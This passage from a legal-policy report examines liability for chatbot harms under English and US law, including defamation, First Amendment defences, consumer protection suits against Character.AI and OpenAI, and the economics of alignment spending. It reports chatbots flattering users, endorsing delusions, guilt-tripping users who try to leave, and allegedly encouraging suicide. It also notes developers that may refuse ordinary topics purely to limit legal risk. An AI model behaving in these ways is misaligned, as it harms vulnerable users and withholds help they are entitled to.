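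English lawyers have considered responsibility for automated statements mostly in defamation law. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), a training company sued Google over text in its search results. The judge held that Google was not the publisher, because a program had produced the results automatically and no one at Google had chosen the words. A chatbot developer could make the same argument, but Google's program had copied the words from a web page, whereas a chatbot's reply may have no outside author.

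The UKJT's draft distinguished primary publishers, who create a defamatory statement, from secondary publishers, who pass on someone else's. Under the final Statement, according to Mishcon de Reya, the test is instead whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A company is more likely to meet this test if its staff review the AI's output before publication, or if it deliberately uses the AI to publish statements to the public as part of its business.

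Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe a scale from commercial publishers that generate text for their own websites to foundation model developers that only license their models. A company that runs its own chatbot falls somewhere between them. It deploys the AI commercially, but each reply goes to one person, and nobody reviews it first.

The test matters directly if a chatbot tells a user something false about another person. Suppose a chatbot falsely confirms the man's suspicion that his neighbour is spying on him, and she finds out. She could argue that the developer authorised the statement by offering the service. She would also have to show serious harm to her reputation, which is difficult if only the man read the statement and he didn't repeat it to others.

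The test matters much less for the user's own illness, because a negligence claim does not require the developer to be the speaker. The law firm Slaughter and May reports the UKJT's suggestion that, even in a claim for negligent misrepresentation, a court should look at the careless decisions about design, testing and deployment that allowed the false output. SCL adds that a company can be responsible for a chatbot's misleading statements if it adopted, authorised or held them out as its own. A business has probably done so if it puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, but probably not if it passes on text clearly labelled as AI output without knowing whether it is true. In the second case, the business may still have been careless in building the chatbot.

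### Garcia and the First Amendment

The second American defence relies on the First Amendment, which forbids the government to restrict freedom of speech. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case, the US Supreme Court established that the amendment also applies to private lawsuits, because a court that orders someone to pay damages for their words is using state power.

The free-speech defence could be more powerful than Section 230. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if chatbot replies are protected speech, most injury claims, including negligence claims, would fail unless the plaintiff could meet the very demanding test for incitement. AEI is a conservative think tank that supports such protection. The test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a case about a speech at a Ku Klux Klan rally, and requires that the speaker intended to produce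 imminent lawless action and that the speech was likely to do so. It fits chatbots badly because a model has no intentions and suicide is not a crime in most states.

Character.AI and Google raised the First Amendment in Garcia's case. As Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters, Judge Anne Conway replied that they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech. She said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. This left the question open, and she could have returned to it after hearing evidence. She also accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech.

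Judge Conway's doubts drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media companies' right to choose which posts to show. Justice Barrett asked whether a company that leaves those choices to an AI model is still expressing anything, since perhaps no human decided what to say. The defendants sought an immediate appeal of Judge Conway's ruling, but she refused permission in July 2025 (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). The case later settled, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

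OpenAI is now using the same free-speech defence in the suit over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a man who died there has asked the federal court to reject it.

### Harmful books, songs and games

Developers can cite many cases in which people failed to recover damages for the effects of words. In *Winter*, the case about the mushroom encyclopaedia, the readers also sued for negligence. They lost because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books, and the court feared that such a duty would discourage publishers from distributing ideas.

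*James v. Meow Media* (2002) followed a school shooting in Kentucky in which a 14-year-old boy killed three pupils. The victims' parents sued the makers of video games, a film and several websites he had used. A federal appeals court held that the companies could not have foreseen his crime and owed them no duty. It also warned that liability would raise serious First Amendment problems, although it did not have to decide them.

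In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records alleged that the lyrics had encouraged him. A California appeal court held that the First Amendment barred their claim. Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier for a general audience, and they did not order anyone to act at a particular time.

A chatbot differs in both timing and audience, because it replies to one person within seconds. The California Supreme Court had dealt with a more similar situation in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced after the disc jockey and killed another driver by forcing him off the road. The court upheld an award against the station and said that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury just because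 words caused it.

Courts have also considered in criminal cases whether the First Amendment protects private messages that encourage suicide. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide after he had second thoughts, and held that the First Amendment did not protect what she told him. But in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), about a man who sought out suicidal people online, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could punish someone for assisting a suicide but not merely for encouraging or advising it. If other courts adopted that distinction for damages claims, a family would have a stronger claim over chatbot replies that gave practical help than over replies that expressed sympathy with the idea of dying.

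### The listener's right to hear

A developer can rely on its users' rights without showing that a model has rights of its own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law under which Americans had to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The court relied on the rights of the people who wanted to read the propaganda, without deciding whether the foreign senders had any. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot about religion or politics has an interest in the answer, whoever or whatever wrote it. If chatbot output had no protection at all, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise the governor.

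That argument is a good reason to give chatbot replies some protection, but not to exempt developers from all liability for injuries. People also have a right to hear what their doctor thinks, and they can still sue if careless advice harms them. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the US Supreme Court treated a counsellor's talk therapy as speech when it ruled against Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. The decision helps developers because it makes it harder to treat therapeutic conversation as mere conduct. But a ban on a point of view is different from a claim by one patient, who has to prove carelessness and injury.

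The subject of the conversation also affects how much protection a reply receives. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the US Supreme Court protected people who had picketed a soldier's funeral, because their signs dealt with matters of public concern. American courts give less protection to speech on purely private matters, and a reply about whether one man's neighbours are watching him concerns almost nobody else. The conversation with the woman in the earlier example who believes that God has spoken to her is also private, but it is about religion, so a judge should be much more reluctant to let a jury decide which answer she ought to have received.

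A claim about a missing age check avoids most of this problem, because an age check doesn't restrict any particular idea. The family of the teenager who died could pursue that claim even if a court held that every reply was protected speech, but the adult with delusions would have little left to sue over.

### Using both defences together

The two defences are difficult to combine. To rely on Section 230, a developer has to say that the replies are someone else's information, but claiming them as its own expression seems to admit that it created them. A federal appeals court used this reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), after a ten-year-old girl died attempting a dangerous challenge that TikTok had recommended to her. The court held that TikTok's recommendations were not third-party content, because the US Supreme Court had treated a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own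 expression in *Moody*.

Developers could lose both the Section 230 and First Amendment defences if a court decides that they built the system that produced the words but did not express anything through them. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues that features which add a platform's own material should have First Amendment protection if they have less protection under Section 230. But the firm notes that Judge Edward Davila cast doubt on this in August 2026, when he refused to block a Californian law that restricts addictive feeds and timed notifications for children without parental consent. The listener's right does not depend on the developer being the speaker, so it avoids the contradiction between the two defences and is probably the better argument for a developer to make.

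English law has no rule that would bar a negligence claim in this way. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires courts to respect freedom of expression, but they can restrict it to protect other people's health if the restriction is proportionate. Free speech was a major reason why the court in *Rhodes* confined liability for harmful words to people who intend serious distress. An English judge would probably consider free speech when deciding how much caution a reasonable developer should build into its chatbot, especially on subjects such as religion and politics.

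## Consumer protection law

Claims about a company's own advertising largely avoid the Section 230 and First Amendment defences, because the company wrote the advertisement and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. Consumer law also avoids two obstacles that defeat many negligence claims. No one has to establish a duty of care, since the company's obligations come from a statute or a contract, and a public authority does not have to prove that anyone became ill.

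### What a paying subscriber can expect

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 adds promises to contracts between businesses and consumers, and these promises differ for digital content and services. The Act defines digital content as data "produced and supplied in digital form", which literally describes a chatbot's replies. But a subscription also looks like a service, because the company keeps running the model for the user. A judge may not have to choose between the two, because the Act allows for mixed contracts and applies each set of rules to the part it fits.

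The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality and lists safety as one aspect of quality. A subscriber who developed a delusional disorder could argue that the chatbot was unsafe without having to prove that the business was careless, even though strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover a chatbot in a browser. The subscriber would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the illness and that this kind of harm was foreseeable when they signed up.

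No English court appears to have ruled on such a claim. The developer would argue that a reasonable person does not expect every reply to be sound. It could also rely on a rule that a consumer cannot complain of a problem the business specifically pointed out before the sale. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is probably too vague, but a warning that long conversations can reinforce false beliefs might be enough.

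If the subscription is a service, the company promises only reasonable care and skill, so the subscriber has to prove carelessness, as in negligence. Anything the company told the subscriber about the service also becomes part of the contract if the subscriber took it into account when deciding to sign up. The Act's remedies for a bad service are repeat performance and a price reduction. These are little use to someone who has spent a month in hospital, but the Act also preserves the ordinary right to damages.

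The many people who use chatbots for free have fewer rights. The digital content rules apply only if the consumer paid a price for the content or for something that came with it. Personal data does not count as a price, although ministers can extend the rules to free content that is causing consumers significant detriment. The rules on services have no express price requirement, so a free user could argue that handing over data was enough to create a contract, but this is unsettled. The Act gives users a remedy if a free app damages their phone through the trader's carelessness, but has no equivalent for damage to their health.

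Normally only the person who made a contract can enforce it, so a bereaved parent has no contract claim unless they set up and paid for the account.

### Contract damages for distress

*Jarvis v Swans Tours* (1972) did much to establish the rule that allows damages for distress when a contract promised enjoyment or peace of mind. A solicitor paid £63.45 for a Christmas skiing holiday after the brochure promised a house party and a yodeller. He was the only guest in the second week, and the yodeller was a local man in working clothes who quickly sang a few songs and left. The trial judge awarded £31.72, and the Court of Appeal raised this to £125 to reflect the solicitor's disappointment.

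*Farley v Skinner* (2001) extended the rule to contracts in which peace of mind is an important purpose but not the only one. A man buying a country house 15 miles from Gatwick Airport asked his surveyor whether aircraft noise would be a problem. The surveyor thought it unlikely, but the house was near a beacon where planes circled while waiting to land. The House of Lords allowed the buyer £10,000, which it considered the very top of the range.

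A subscriber to a companion app that advertises comfort and company could rely on both cases, but would have to show that the provider broke a promise and that the breach caused the distress. Distress over an hour-long outage is unlikely to be enough, because few providers promise uninterrupted access.

A parent who pays for a family account because it offers safety alerts may have the best claim of this type, since the alerts' sole purpose is arguably peace of mind. If the company carelessly failed to send an alert, the parent could seek damages for distress in contract, without satisfying the rules on secondary victims that defeat most bereaved parents' claims in negligence. Those damages would be modest. A claim for depression resulting from the failure would be worth more but be much harder to win, because the company would argue that it never took on that risk.

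Contract claims of up to £10,000 normally go to the small claims track, where many people represent themselves and the loser rarely pays the winner's legal costs. This makes a claim for £2,000 realistic, at least if the evidence is simple.

### Exclusion clauses

Section 65, in Part 2 of the Act, stops businesses from excluding liability for injury, including mental impairment, caused by negligence. Under the same section, a user does not accept a risk merely by knowing that a term about it exists or by agreeing to that term, for example by ticking a box.

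The rule also protects people without a contract. St John's Chambers' *The Consumer Rights Act 2015 and personal injury litigation* (2018) explains that the Act treats a notice to consumers, such as one on a website, much like a contract term. A disclaimer on a free chatbot's home page is therefore no more effective than one in a subscription agreement.

Section 65 covers only negligence, but other provisions cover most of what it leaves out. A business cannot exclude its obligation to supply digital content of satisfactory quality. Under the Act's general fairness test, a term is unfair if it causes a significant imbalance between the parties, contrary to good faith. Schedule 2 lists terms that may fail this test, including terms that exclude liability for a consumer's death or injury caused by anything the business did or failed to do. A developer also cannot avoid the rules on unfair terms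 by choosing Californian law if the contract has a close connection with the UK.

### The Competition and Markets Authority

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 governs how businesses treat consumers before, during and after a sale. Its unfair trading rules, which took effect in April 2025, prohibit misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive practices, and can apply to free products. In most cases, a practice is prohibited only if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about the product that they would not otherwise have taken, such as subscribing or not cancelling.

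The average consumer is normally assumed to be reasonably well informed and careful. But if a business could foresee that a practice would affect a particularly vulnerable group, the test is its effect on an average member of that group. People can be vulnerable because of their age, mental health, credulity or circumstances. An advertisement that tells lonely people a chatbot is "always there for you, like a therapist" would be judged by whether it is likely to mislead someone who is isolated and depressed, even if it might not fool most adults.

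Under the Act, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence. A company whose companion chatbot begs users not to cancel would be easier to pursue under this rule than under *Rhodes*, because the regulator would not have to prove that the company intended to cause severe distress. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that popular companion apps used tactics such as guilt in more than a third of their replies to users who said goodbye. The Act less clearly covers a plea to keep talking, because the user is deciding whether to continue the conversation, not whether to keep the subscription. A reply that endorses a delusion is even further from the Act's purpose, unless it also leads the user to buy something.

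The regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), can now decide without going to court that a business has broken these rules, and fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order the business to compensate consumers. In November 2025 the CMA opened its first eight investigations under these powers, into pricing and sales tactics at companies such as ticket resellers and driving schools. It does not appear to have taken public action against any chatbot provider over users' mental health. The nearest British example comes from data protection law. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks of its My AI chatbot, particularly to children, but it closed the case the following year after Snap carried out a fuller assessment.

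Consumers have only limited rights to sue over unfair trading. The 2024 Act lets ministers create new rights, but for now it keeps those in regulations from 2008. Under these, a consumer can sue over a misleading statement or an aggressive practice, but not over a misleading omission. The practice must have been a significant factor in the consumer's decision to make the contract or pay. The consumer can then get a discount of 25% to 100% of the price. They can also get damages for foreseeable financial loss or distress, unless the business shows that it took all reasonable precautions. For someone paying £20 a month, the discount is small. Lawyers also cannot easily combine thousands of such claims, because English law allows class actions that include everyone affected unless they opt out only for breaches of competition law.

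### The American attorneys general

American states have been much more active. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that the app encouraged suicide, self-injury and isolation (Kentucky Attorney General's Office, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that other states would adapt the complaint to their own consumer laws.

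Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) relies mainly on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Under that law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to their detriment. Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe and adequately tested, and that it targeted parents with social media posts about teenagers' safety. It also alleges that ChatGPT's emotive language and use of "I" falsely suggest that it has human characteristics.

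OpenAI's best answer to some of these claims is that the statements are too vague to be false. It is hard to test, for example, whether safety is "core to our mission". Florida has a stronger case where it can compare a specific promise with what the product did. It says that parents receive alerts only if they have linked their account to the child's, and then only in "limited situations", which could make a broad assurance to parents misleading. The complaint also includes many examples that have little to do with mental harm, such as lawyers' invented citations and bad tax advice. These may help prove that ChatGPT is unreliable, but they do not show that OpenAI misled anyone about psychiatric risks.

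Florida's second theory, unfairness, does not depend on what OpenAI said. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The risk-utility test for defective products involves a similar comparison. The argument that users can avoid the harm by closing the app is weak when the user is 12 or has lost touch with reality. Florida also argues that the law covers free users, because OpenAI provides ChatGPT in exchange for money or "valuable consumer data". English law on digital content does not treat data as payment.

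The eight states that sued on 14 October 2026 make similar allegations. Bernard and Hendrix report that the main charge is unfounded claims of safety, and that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states say that OpenAI created a false impression of safety through its nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, and age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app.

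In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan uses Arizona's claims as a guide to those of the other states. Arizona alleges that OpenAI made false statements about safety and human oversight, and concealed its use of human-like mannerisms and sycophancy to make users dependent. It separately claims that offering an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks is unfair. Arkansas adds claims outside consumer law for negligence, public nuisance and defective design. Because the states sued separately, each can seek a jury of its own residents, but nine courts (including Florida's) could reach different conclusions about the same advertisements.

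Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states seek civil penalties, damages and orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. Some also ask the courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Florida had already asked its court in September to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. An order about how to develop future models would be harder to justify than an order to withdraw a false advertisement, because it is much further removed from the deception.

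OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Those measures may help the company resist an order about its current conduct, but they are less useful against claims about what it told parents before introducing them.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. SiliconANGLE's *FTC questions OpenAI, Meta and others over child protections in AI companions* (2025) lists the seven companies that received orders, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how the companies evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions, limit harm to children and teenagers, and tell users and parents about the risks. It also asked how they design their characters and measure users' engagement.

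The FTC's orders are part of a study, not a prosecution, and DLA Piper (2025) warns that such studies often take years to produce a public report. The orders could still matter to injured users, because a company that has described its tests to the FTC will find it awkward to give a court a different account.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the demands reportedly run to more than 50 pages each and include requests for marketing materials. The investigation focuses more on safety and security incidents than on mental health. Even if the FTC sues, users may receive nothing. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the agency's usual power to seek court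 orders does not allow it to make companies repay consumers. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves.

### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, lets individuals sue. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but excludes customer service bots and certain video game characters. A general-purpose chatbot with memory may well qualify, regardless of how its developer labels it.

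The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. It must have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. From July 2027, the operator must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

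Lennett's *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* quotes Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, as saying that it would give families "a private right to pursue legal actions". Under the final law, anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" because of a violation can recover lawyers' fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. They can also ask a court for an order against the practice.

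The value of a claim may depend on how courts count violations. Suppose an operator knows that a girl is 14 and fails to show her 40 break reminders over a summer. She can claim $40,000 if each missing reminder is a violation, but only $1,000 if the faulty system counts as a single violation. In both cases she has to show that the missing reminders injured her, which is harder than showing that they were missing.

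SB 243 is most useful to families of teenagers who died, since it gives them a clear statutory standard for crisis procedures. It does little for adults with delusions, because they usually know they are talking to an AI and the law does not require operators to prevent sycophancy or the endorsement of false beliefs.

### Users who saw the safety claim and users who did not

Suppose Anna and Beth each come to depend on the same chatbot, and neither has a diagnosable psychiatric illness. Anna subscribed because the company claimed on its website that it had tested the chatbot to make sure it did not encourage emotional reliance. The company had run no such test. Beth subscribed on a friend's recommendation and never saw the website.

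In England, Anna has a good claim. The statement influenced her decision, so it is probably a term of her contract, and it is also misleading under the 2008 regulations. She should get some of her money back and perhaps a modest sum for distress. A screenshot of the page would be useful evidence, because companies often rewrite their websites. Beth cannot use the statement, so she would have to show that the chatbot was of unsatisfactory quality or that the company was careless, and also that peace of mind was an important purpose of her subscription.

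The CMA could act against the company without hearing from either of them. An American attorney general could do the same, because the usual test is whether the statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Arizona's claims of concealment and unfairness would also cover Beth's situation, since they concern what the company hid from users and how it designed the product.

In America, Anna is again better placed than Beth to bring a private claim. California's unfair competition statute requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that the person leading a class action must have relied on the deception, but that other members of the class need not prove that they did. But in *Pfizer v. Superior Court* (2010), a Californian appeal court excluded mouthwash buyers from a class because they had never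 seen the misleading advertisements. Beth would probably be left out of Anna's class action for the same reason.

### Who receives the money

Consumer law is the most promising route for the dependent user in the fourth example, whose negligence claim fails because there is no diagnosed illness. A regulator can stop the practices that encouraged the dependence, and a paying subscriber may get a refund and some compensation for distress. These remedies are a poor substitute for a negligence claim when someone is seriously ill. A man who has lost his career to a psychotic illness needs compensation for years of lost earnings, which a discount on his subscription will not cover. His only strong claim under these statutes is the untested argument that unsafe digital content caused his illness.

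Penalties generally go to the government. A CMA fine goes to the Treasury, and the Florida statute lets the state claim up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court treated each of 5,000 misled parents as a separate violation, OpenAI could owe $50 million, none of which would automatically go to those parents. Florida also seeks restitution for consumers, but the amount would normally depend on what they paid, not on how ill they became.

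State suits can still win sums no individual claimant could. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, puts Meta's August settlement over children's safety at $18 billion. A similar settlement with OpenAI could pay for treatment services or a compensation fund if the states insisted on it. Otherwise, users who became ill would have to bring their own claims, although evidence the states had made public could help them prove what the company knew.

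## How liability could change spending on alignment

The risk of having to pay damages gives developers a reason to spend more on alignment, which means making an AI model's behaviour match what its users and society need. A standard economic model suggests that this incentive will be weak, because developers would pay for only a small part of the harm. The economic model is less useful for predicting whether they would improve training or spend the money on precautions that mainly help their defence in court.

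### The economic model of accidents

A company can usually prevent some harm by spending more on care, but each extra pound tends to prevent less than the one before. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the resulting trade-off. If *x* is the company's spending and *H*(*x*) is the expected harm at that level of spending (the probability of an accident multiplied by its cost), society does best when this total is as small as possible:

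*x* + *H*(*x*)

A developer that pays for all the harm bears the whole total itself, so it chooses the level of spending that is best for society. If it pays only a fraction *q* of the harm, it minimises a different sum:

*x* + *qH*(*x*)

Suppose *H*(*x*) = 100/(1 + *x*), with all amounts in millions of pounds a year, so a developer that spends nothing causes £100 million of harm. A developer will keep spending until another pound saves it only a pound in damages, which happens when *x* = 10√*q* − 1.

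| Share of harm the developer pays (*q*) | Its spending | Harm | Cost to the developer | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 50 | 3 | 51 |

A developer that pays for a quarter of the harm its chatbot causes would stop spending on alignment at £4 million. A fifth million would prevent about £3.3 million of harm but save the developer only about £0.8 million, which is less than it costs. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real relationship between alignment spending and psychiatric harm.

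Customers can also give a company a reason to be careful. In Shavell's model, liability is unnecessary if buyers know how risky each company's product is, because they pay less for a dangerous one. If they know only the average risk, no company can charge more for being careful, so without liability none takes care. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that large technology companies already advertise their safety measures to attract customers. But users have trouble judging the risk from sycophancy, since many like being flattered.

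### Why developers would pay for only part of the harm

English law does not compensate some of the harm, because it requires a diagnosable illness and rejects most relatives' claims. Many people who could still claim cannot prove that the chatbot caused their illness. Others never sue, and those who do often settle for less than they lost.

*q* is the product of these shares. Suppose the law recognises 80% of the harm, people can prove the cause of half of that, a fifth of those people sue, and they settle for half their losses on average. Then *q* is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.04, and the developer in the example spends £1 million instead of £9 million. If twice as many people sued, it would spend about £1.8 million, and the harm would fall from £50 million to about £35 million.

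A fifth may be an optimistic guess. Localio and colleagues (1991) compared hospital records in New York with malpractice claims and estimated that fewer than 2% of patients whom doctors had negligently injured made a claim.

Shavell explains why people may bring too few claims. Suppose an accident causes a loss of 100 and suing costs the victim 200, but the threat of a suit would make the company spend 1 on a precaution that almost always prevents the accident. Victims won't sue because they would lose money, so the company doesn't take the precaution. The English claim for the teenager who died has the same problem, since the experts could cost more than the family would recover.

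Liability can also lead to too many lawsuits. Shavell notes that car accidents produce about half of American injury litigation, although drivers may be careful mainly because they fear being hurt. If bad publicity and regulators already push developers to be careful, lawsuits could similarly add legal costs without adding much safety.

The rules on causation can make the incentive too weak or too strong. At a relative risk of 1.5, the developer in the earlier example paid for none of the five illnesses it caused, while at 2.5 it paid for all the illnesses it caused and ten that it did not. If courts relied only on such statistics, a developer would have a strong reason to reduce the relative risk to 2 but no reason to reduce it further.

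Punitive damages, state penalties and the company's own legal costs all add to the pressure to spend on alignment. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so once the likely claims exceed its assets, further harm costs it nothing more. Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests that this limit matters.

### Negligence compared with strict liability

In Shavell's basic model, negligence and strict liability lead to the same level of care. If a court decides that a reasonable developer would spend £9 million, a developer that would have to pay for all the harm if it spent less will spend exactly £9 million and owe nothing.

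Negligence and strict liability create different incentives when a court cannot observe everything the company does. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. A judge cannot find this out, so the negligence standard cannot include it, and a driver who worries only about negligence claims has too little reason to check. Under strict liability, drivers pay for the accident whether or not anyone knows how often they checked, so they have a reason to take every useful precaution.

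A judge can easily see whether a chatbot had a crisis filter, but will struggle to decide whether its developer put enough effort into finding out why the model agrees with paranoid users. Suppose a filter and a change to training would each cost £2 million, the filter would prevent £5 million of harm, and the change would prevent £20 million. A strictly liable developer that pays for a quarter of the harm would avoid £1.25 million in damages with the filter and £5 million with the change, so it would choose the change. If a court hearing a negligence claim considered only filters, the developer might buy the filter and leave the training as it was.

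Strict liability also affects how widely a company offers its product. In the example, even a developer that spends £9 million on alignment causes £10 million of harm. Under negligence it owes nothing for that harm, so it has no financial reason to consider whether offering the chatbot to 13-year-olds is worth the risk.

Negligence can work better than strict liability when developers pay for only part of the harm. Suppose *q* is 0.36. A strictly liable developer spends £5 million on alignment. Under negligence, it could spend £5 million and pay £6 million in damages, or spend £9 million and pay no damages. It chooses to spend £9 million because that is cheaper overall. But this advantage disappears if a careless developer pays only for harm that proper care would have prevented, as the "but for" test requires. Its damages then fall to £2.4 million, which makes spending £5 million the cheaper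 option.

Product liability falls between the two. The jury still has to judge the design under the risk-utility test, so developers again have a reason to favour precautions a jury can understand.

### The case for liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, is the best-known supporter of using liability to make AI safer. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that AI companies take too many risks because other people bear much of the harm. Weil wants strict liability, because a company that must pay for any harm it causes has a reason to look for new ways to prevent it. A negligence rule requires only established precautions, and a regulator would have to know in advance which precautions to demand.

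This is a good argument for sycophancy. Developers know much more about how training affects a model than judges or regulators do, and the best methods may not exist yet. A company that expected to pay for every delusion its chatbot worsened would want to know which training signals were responsible. It could also compare the cost of changing those signals with the cost of a filter, without waiting for a court to say which it should have used.

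Weil would also require insurance and allow punitive damages for some near misses. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion, so each person could receive another $20 million in punitive damages. Someone suing over a chatbot's sycophancy would have to show that it was a sign of a much larger danger, which would be speculative. English courts also award punitive damages only in narrow circumstances, such as when a defendant calculated that breaking the law would be profitable.

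Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung also support liability, but mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives, and they worry that strict liability would discourage innovation. Weil replies that it would discourage only products whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise products with wider benefits.

Weil accepts that liability does not work for harm the law refuses to compensate. Such harm includes most emotional dependence in England. Liability also gives companies little reason to fund research that helps every developer, because the company that pays receives only part of the benefit.

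### How liability could buy the wrong precautions

Weil's reply about innovation depends on the developer receiving the benefits of its chatbot as well as paying for the harm. Suppose a developer earns £1 from each of 1,000 late-night conversations with lonely people, who value them at £20 each, and the conversations cause £5,000 of expected harm. Society gains £15,000 overall. But with full liability the developer loses £4,000, so it ends the conversations. If it pays for only 4% of the harm, it continues them. Low liability therefore protects some useful conversations as well as some harmful ones.

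*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) warns that liability alone may produce excessive caution in AI legal advice while the technology is still uncertain. A chatbot developer worried about liability could similarly add disclaimers, refuse to discuss sadness or close the accounts of people who mention a diagnosis. These measures would reduce the developer's legal risk without making the model less likely to endorse a delusion.

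A company may also do less internal research if the results could become evidence against it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes this problem in cyber insurance, where companies and insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury findings that might prove negligence. A chatbot developer has a similar reason not to estimate how many users its model has made ill. Ignorance is not a complete defence, but plaintiffs cannot use a study that was never done. The paper recommends disclosure rules and an incident database that accepts anonymous reports.

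Weil conceded in an online discussion that companies might remove the visible warning signs that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the underlying danger. For example, a crisis filter could catch explicit statements about suicide while the model went on agreeing with everything else the user said.

But the divide between filters and training can change once researchers publish standard tests for sycophancy, because a judge can then ask whether the developer ran them and what it did about the results. Lawsuits can speed up this change by making internal tests public.

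### Evidence from medicine and manufacturing

Studies of doctors and manufacturers support both sides. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied American soldiers, who could not sue over negligent care at military hospitals. They found suggestive evidence that this immunity reduced spending on hospital care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of the care that doctors add because they might be sued may therefore do little for patients.

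*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), by contrast, found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after five states capped damages for medical negligence. The two results are compatible, because liability can prevent some mistakes while also leading to unnecessary tests.

Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that moderate product liability costs were associated with more spending on research and development, while very high costs were associated with less. This fits Weil's argument that companies will pay to find safer designs, but only while liability costs are moderate. The comparison with chatbots is loose because manufacturers and hospitals had decades of experience with liability claims and often knew how to prevent the injuries.

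### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

Character.AI made its first changes on the day Megan Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. In October 2024 it introduced measures to stop minors having sexual conversations with its characters. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would start checking ages and end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit minors' chats to two hours a day at first, and later to less.

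When Character.AI banned teens from talking to its chatbots, it cited questions from regulators (Nolan 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Its statement, which the journalist Gavin Boyle quotes, also mentions recent news reports. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families suing the company, told Bloomberg Government that he had not seen another company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation (*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*).

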